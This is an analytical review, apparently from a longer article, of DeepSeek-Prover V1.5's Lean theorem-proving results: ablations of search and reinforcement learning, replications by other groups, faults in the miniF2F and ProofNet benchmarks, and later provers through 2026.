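| V1.5-RL with search | not given | 16 × 6,400 | 62.7% | 153 |
| V1.5-RL with search and both prompt styles | not given | 32 × 6,400 | 63.5% | 155 |

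More than half of the improvement came before reinforcement learning and search. V1.5-SFT solved 18 more problems than V1, though it also had about 1.6 times as many attempts. Reinforcement learning added seven problems, search added six, and the setup in the last row of the table added two. That setup used up to 204,800 generations per problem, half with comments and half without. Xin and colleagues report that a search of this size takes up to 48 hours on 48 A100 GPUs and about 2,000 CPUs.

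The previous best score was 54.5%, from InternLM2-StepProver, a 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues had released a month earlier. Its budget of 64 × 32 × 100 also comes to 204,800, but in single tactics rather than complete proofs. V1.5-RL averaged 54.9% with 3,200 complete proofs and no search. At about 500 tokens per proof, that is as much text as 204,800 tactics of eight tokens each, so V1.5's lead is not due only to its larger budget.

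Only eight of the 33 problems that V1.5 gained over V1 come from the AMC, AIME or IMO. The others are MATH exercises and custom problems. The full system solved three of the 20 IMO problems.

The last two problems were one from the IMO and one about induction. The paper prints one proof of each kind as examples that V1.5 found only without comments, and these are probably the same two problems. The induction problem asks for a proof that the product of (1 + 1/2ᵏ), for k from 1 to n, is less than 5/2. The Lean version of the inequality is:

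```
(∏ k in Finset.Icc 1 n, 1 + (1 : ℝ) / 2 ^ k) < 5 / 2
```

Lean applies the product sign only to the 1 before the plus sign. It treats the rest as a separate term, in which k can be any natural number. The statement therefore means 1 + 1/2ᵏ < 5/2, which is obvious because 1/2ᵏ is at most 1. The printed proof confirms this reading, since it uses a fact about 2ᵏ outside the product, where the product's index k would not exist. The mistake is in the benchmark's statement, not the proof, but V1.5 gets credit for a much easier problem than the one described in words.

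### What search and comments added

Xin and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. In this table, the results for the smaller budget are averages and standard deviations from four runs, while each row's result for the larger budget comes from a single run.

| Version | 4 × 6,400 | 16 × 6,400 | Problems at 16 × 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.6% ± 0.6 | 62.7% | 153 |
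| Without reinforcement learning | 56.3% ± 0.3 | 59.0% | 144 |
| Without the reward for new states | 58.2% ± 0.3 | 61.1% | 149 |
| With the ordinary bound | 58.6% ± 0.3 | 60.7% | 148 |
| Without tactic states in the prompt | 58.4% ± 0.3 | 61.1% | 149 |
| Without search | 58.4% ± 0.5 | 60.2% | 147 |

Differences of one or two problems in the single runs mean little. The conference paper gives two scores for the ordinary bound at 16 × 6,400, 60.7% in one table and 61.1% in another. The repeated runs at the smaller budget are better evidence. In those runs, the full system beat each weakened search by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, and the weakened searches did about as well as no search. RMaxTS seems to need all three ingredients, and its benefit is real but small. DeepSeek compared these designs on the test set, which may have favoured the final one slightly.

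The six problems that search added at the larger budget were five MATH exercises and one custom algebra problem. With 3,200 attempts, search made almost no difference to the score (55.0% against 54.9%), but it cut the average number of new tokens per attempt from 496 to 245, because each attempt reuses part of an earlier proof.

Comments also make proofs longer. Without search, proofs averaged 496 tokens with comments and 110 without, so a fair comparison allows more attempts without comments. V1.5-RL scored 58.4% with comments at 25,600 attempts and 57.4% without them at 102,400 attempts, which takes roughly the same amount of text. With far fewer attempts, the advantage of comments disappears, as V1.5-RL scored 50.0% with comments at 32 attempts and 50.5% without them at 128.

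### ProofNet and the claim of a general improvement

On the ProofNet test set, V1.5-RL with search scored 25.3%, or 47 of 186 problems, with a budget of 25,600 generations per problem. The previous best was InternLM2-StepProver's 18.1%, but that score covers all 371 ProofNet problems and comes from a single search with 3,200 tactics. With 3,200 generations, V1.5-RL scored 21.5%, which is still higher, although each generation can contain many tactics.

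Reinforcement learning helped on ProofNet only at smaller budgets. It raised the test score from 15.9% to 18.2% at 128 attempts and from 21.0% to 22.0% at 3,200. At 25,600 attempts, V1.5-SFT and V1.5-RL both scored 23.7%. With tree search at the same budget, V1.5-SFT solved one more problem than V1.5-RL, scoring 25.8% against 25.3%.

*DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made a model's most common answer correct more often, but did not increase the share of problems with at least one correct answer among many attempts. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. In the August 2024 version of the V1.5 paper, Xin and colleagues contrast this with their own results, which they call "a genuine enhancement of fundamental capabilities". The 2025 conference version omits that sentence but still describes the improvement as general.

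The miniF2F scores support the claim that reinforcement learning let V1.5 solve more problems at large budgets. V1.5-RL's lead over V1.5-SFT grew from 1.2 points at 128 attempts to 2.8 points at 102,400. If reinforcement learning had only made easy proofs more frequent, the lead should have shrunk as V1.5-SFT got more attempts. On ProofNet, the lead shrank and then vanished, possibly because the training theorems were closer to miniF2F's school and competition problems than to undergraduate mathematics. The large ProofNet runs were not repeated, and a difference of one problem can't rule out a small benefit. But the evidence for a benefit at large budgets comes only from miniF2F.

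## Tests by other researchers, and the scores since 2024

Other groups have since tested V1.5-SFT and V1.5-RL themselves and repeated the training step between them.

### Repeating the reinforcement learning

He and colleagues trained V1.5-SFT with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, nearly all from Lean Workbook, because DeepSeek had not released the theorems it used. They held back another 200 for testing. With 1 to 16 attempts per theorem, the new model clearly beat V1.5-SFT. Its lead shrank with more attempts, and at the largest budgets, up to 512 attempts, it did worse than V1.5-SFT. The size of that loss is uncertain because the result at 512 comes from a single trial, in which each theorem counts for half a percentage point.

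To find the cause, He and colleagues took the correct proofs from the first 800 training problems and ranked each problem's proofs by their probability under V1.5-SFT. Training had usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest ones. They call this rank bias. GRPO's formula doesn't favour likely proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters.

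Rare proofs matter most when a model gets many attempts at each theorem. Suppose training raises the chance of proving a theorem in one attempt by a fifth. If that chance was already one in two, the model would have found a proof within 512 attempts anyway. If it was one in 512, the chance of success within 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%.

Their main remedy, the "unlikeliness reward", reduces the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to generate. In a group of 32, a correct proof gets about 0.75 if it is the most likely and close to 1 if it is the least likely. Wrong proofs still get 0. They also updated the model twice on each batch of proofs. The first update shifts the probabilities of the likely proofs to the limit beyond which GRPO ignores further changes, so the second mainly affects the rare ones.

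Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 9,600 theorems. V1.5-SFT proved 7,707 of them without further training. With plain GRPO it proved 7,860, with either remedy alone just over 8,000, and with both 8,065. The GRPO models made their attempts during training, which used each theorem only once, so they had not trained on a theorem before trying to prove it.

For miniF2F, He and colleagues trained a model with both remedies on 11,000 theorems. In their own measurements, it scored 50.6% at 128 attempts, against 49.2% for V1.5-SFT and 51.2% for V1.5-RL. Their training roughly matched DeepSeek's on this test, but they give no miniF2F score for plain GRPO, so it is unclear how much the remedies contributed. Their V1.5-RL score also provides an independent check on the 51.6% DeepSeek had reported.

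This doesn't show that DeepSeek's own training had the same flaw. He and colleagues used different theorems, trained on them only once, and cut the learning rate to a fifth of DeepSeek's because training was unstable at the original rate in their setup. Their largest budget was also 200 times smaller than DeepSeek's 102,400 attempts.

A second group saw no such decline, though over a much narrower range of attempts. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained V1.5-SFT on more proofs, then applied GRPO. After GRPO, the model solved four more miniF2F problems at 32 attempts (54.9% to 56.6%) and six more at 128 (56.7% to 59.0%). For GRPO, they chose theorems that the model had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts, so the choice of theorems may matter as much as the method.

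### A larger and broader benchmark

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 5,560 problems, from high-school olympiads to undergraduate courses. Language models translated the problems into Lean, and other models translated them back to check that the meaning had not changed. Provers such as V1.5 then tried to prove each statement's negation, as V1 had done with its training data, and this step removed 1.6% of the statements. Twelve experts at the level of olympiad medallists checked the rest. Huajian Xin, the first author of both DeepSeek papers, also co-authored *FormalMATH*, so the test is not fully independent.

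With 32 attempts per problem, V1.5-RL proved 10.2% of the problems in FormalMATH and V1.5-SFT proved 9.0%. V1.5-RL had scored 50.0% on miniF2F with the same number of attempts. The best system Yu and colleagues tested, Kimina-Prover, proved only 16.5% of FormalMATH. A high miniF2F score was evidently a poor guide to these models' performance on a wider range of mathematics.

Yu and colleagues found that provers did best in algebra and much worse in areas such as calculus. For example, Goedel-Prover, which another group fine-tuned from V1.5-Base, proved 17.5% of the high-school algebra problems, 5.2% of those in calculus and none in discrete mathematics. They attribute this to its training data, about two thirds of which was algebra and applied mathematics. V1.5 probably has a similar weakness, since its synthetic theorems came from web problems that were mostly algebra and number theory.

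Yu and colleagues used a subset of 425 problems for larger budgets. The table shows V1.5's results on this subset alongside the other comparisons of V1.5-SFT and V1.5-RL, all without tree search, and gives the lead in percentage points.

| Test | Attempts | V1.5-SFT | V1.5-RL | Lead of V1.5-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% | 1.2 |
| | 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% | 1.6 |
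| | 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% | 2.8 |
| He and colleagues, miniF2F | 32 | 47.1% | 49.2% | 2.1 |
| | 128 | 49.2% | 51.2% | 2.0 |
| He and colleagues, 200 held-back theorems | 32 | 78.3% | 84.8% | 6.5 |
| | 128 | 83.1% | 87.5% | 4.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, FormalMATH subset | 32 | 40.40% | 47.98% | 7.6 |
| | 3,200 | 46.82% | 50.35% | 3.5 |

V1.5-RL's lead grows with the number of attempts only in DeepSeek's runs. In the other tests it stays level or shrinks, as one would expect if reinforcement learning mainly made V1.5 more reliable on theorems it could already prove. But the two cases where it shrinks have other possible explanations. The held-back theorems were easy for both models, which left little room for a lead at 128 attempts. Yu and colleagues chose the 425 problems so that V1.5-RL could solve about half of them with a small number of attempts, which favours V1.5-RL at 32 attempts. No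 outside test went beyond 3,200 attempts. DeepSeek's result at 102,400 may well be right for miniF2F, but these tests give little reason to expect the same on other problems.

On the same subset, with 3,200 attempts, V1.5-RL solved 51.7% of the problems when it wrote comments and 49.8% when it didn't. (The table's 50.35% is a slightly different figure for proofs without comments.) Supplying a solution in ordinary language gave 51.2%, no better than letting the model write its own comments. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions. The model proved this on its own by using remainders after division by 13. With a supplied solution, it used remainders after division by 7 and failed. The supplied argument is wrong, although Yu and colleagues call it correct in outline. If 7 divides both x and y, then x³ + y⁴ and 7 both leave remainder 0, so there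 is no contradiction. No prover could have completed that argument, so the example doesn't show whether correct guidance helps.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Ospanov and colleagues, who had found mismatches in more than half of the miniF2F problems, corrected over 300 of the 488 Lean statements and made two new versions of the benchmark. In the first, each formal statement matches its description in words but still gives the answer where the original did. The second restores the olympiad and AMC problems to their competition form, so the prover often has to find the answer as well as prove it.

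V1.5-RL solved 122 test problems in the original version, 100 in the first corrected version and 93 in the second, with 32 attempts per problem. The drop from 122 to 100 is the better measure of how much the original's faults had raised the score, because the second corrected version is also harder. Much of that drop came from 45 problems whose original statements were far too easy. V1.5-RL solved 21 of these before correction and ten after.

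Some faults had lowered the score instead. Sixteen of the original statements, 13 of them in the test set, could not be proved because of errors such as missing brackets. After repairs, V1.5-RL proved four of the 13. Overall, the faults together had raised its score by nine percentage points. Ospanov and colleagues did not test V1.5's tree search, so the effect on the 63.5% record is unknown.

Faults are just as common in ProofNet. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) examined two Lean 4 versions, one from DeepSeek, and found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries. Both versions were direct translations from Lean 3 with few changes. V1.5 therefore scored its 25.3% on a test in which nearly a third of the statements may be wrong, and the count alone doesn't show whether the mistakes raised or lowered the score.

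One ProofNet exercise omits the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, but the statement is still true, and more general. The theorem needs only a complement to a certain subspace, and every subspace has one, even in infinite dimensions. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), who cite the exercise in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe the condition as necessary for the theorem.

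Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F, ProofNet and FormalMATH. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a machine-checked certificate confirmed a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. These totals count some problems several times because many versions are copies of one another.

The number of miniF2F versions is also a problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used ones and note that researchers often don't say which one they used. Google DeepMind maintains another, a fork of Zheng and colleagues' repository with all known false statements removed and many others strengthened. Even if DeepSeek tested V1 and V1.5 on different Lean 4 versions of miniF2F, the effect was probably small, because V1's score at 128 attempts was almost the same in both papers. Comparisons with systems from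 2025 and 2026 are less reliable.

Lean itself can also accept a bad proof. Before version 4.20.0, a bug allowed the tactic `apply?` to report success without a kernel-checked proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, V1.5's successor, to this bug, including one on miniF2F. V1.5 ran on Lean 4.9.0, which predates the fix, but that alone is not evidence that any of its proofs relied on the bug.

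### What DeepSeek released, and what others built from it

On their release page, Xin and colleagues offer V1's weights (its trained parameters) and a synthetic dataset, under terms that allow commercial use. They don't say there how many of the eight million proofs the dataset contains. For V1.5, DeepSeek released the three models and a program for running Lean from Python, which He and colleagues found more robust than earlier open tools. Outsiders don't have the theorems used in V1.5's reinforcement learning, so they can test the models and build on them but can't repeat the training exactly.

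The most informative reuse is *Goedel-Prover* (2025), which started from V1.5-Base. Its team translated problems into 1.64 million Lean statements and used expert iteration to find proofs for more than 800,000 of them. Fine-tuning on these proofs, without reinforcement learning, gave 57.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, against 50.0% for V1.5-RL. Both models have the same base, so the difference comes from their later training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had added only 1.8 points with 32 attempts, so better fine-tuning evidently could raise the score more.

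Goedel-Prover also needed far less computation than V1.5-RL. Zhang and colleagues list it at 62.7% with 3,200 attempts, a score V1.5-RL had reached only with tree search and 102,400 generations. Faulty statements in miniF2F don't explain its lead, since Ospanov and colleagues measured 48.4% for Goedel-Prover and 41.0% for V1.5-RL on the first corrected version.

RMaxTS seems to have had less influence than the models. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) notes that *BFS-Prover* (2025) argued for simple best-first search, the kind GPT-f had used. According to *BFS-Prover*, this search can outperform Monte-Carlo tree search when a large pre-trained model proposes the tactics and no critic scores the states. BFS-Prover reached 73.0% on miniF2F, but it has a different base model from V1.5, so its higher score doesn't show which search is better.

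Best-first search did badly with V1.5 itself. On the FormalMATH subset, Yu and colleagues used V1.5-RL to propose one tactic at a time for such a search. It solved 17.4% of the problems with a budget of 102,400 tactics, whereas generating 32 complete proofs per problem had solved 48.0%. V1.5 was trained to write whole proofs, so the low score reflects its training more than the search method.

DeepSeek appears to have dropped RMaxTS for its next prover. Kripner and Straka place DeepSeek-Prover-V2 among the systems that write a complete proof without feedback from Lean along the way.

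### Scores since August 2024

V1.5 set its record among published systems that work in Lean. In July 2024, a month before V1.5's release, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which also writes Lean proofs. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. V1.5 solved three of the 20 older olympiad problems in miniF2F, some of them in simplified form. But AlphaProof's code and training data are closed, so other researchers couldn't build on it as they did on V1.5.

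Open models improved quickly in 2025. Yu and colleagues cite 80.7% on miniF2F for Kimina-Prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose largest version has 671 billion parameters, scored 82.4% with 32 attempts, and DeepSeek reported 88.9% with more attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 then reached 88.1% with only 32 attempts. By June 2026, the 32-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover had reached 93.0%. The 4-billion-parameter version, which is smaller than V1 or V1.5, scored 86.1% with 32 attempts.

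Kripner and Straka give a score of 99.6% for ByteDance's Seed-Prover, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) notes reported scores of 100% for recent systems. These scores must come from corrected statements, because 13 of the 244 problems in the original test set are unprovable, which makes the highest possible score there 231, or 94.7%. High scores may also depend partly on familiarity with the problems. Every model the Pythagoras-Prover team tested lost accuracy when the team altered the miniF2F statements.

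Scores near V1's level now take much less computation. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on proof steps from Mathlib. It then learned from its own searches for about 45 hours on eight GPUs. It scored 50.8% on miniF2F with 16 attempts, each a tree search of 512 steps. They tested it on Google DeepMind's corrected versions of the problem statements, so the score isn't directly comparable with V1's 50.0%. They estimate that NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. Unlike DeepSeek, they released all their training data and code.

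Researchers now test the strongest systems on harder problems, such as those in PutnamBench, which come from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. In February 2025, Goedel-Prover led the PutnamBench ranking by solving seven problems. Pythagoras-Prover solved 93 of 672 in 2026. Later that year, EasyProver, a system by Ganguly and colleagues, solved 669 of the 672 and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. EasyProver uses Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5 with no extra training. The model splits a proof into parts and assigns them to copies of itself, using more than 300 copies for the hardest proofs. Like V1, EasyProver can try to prove that a statement is false.
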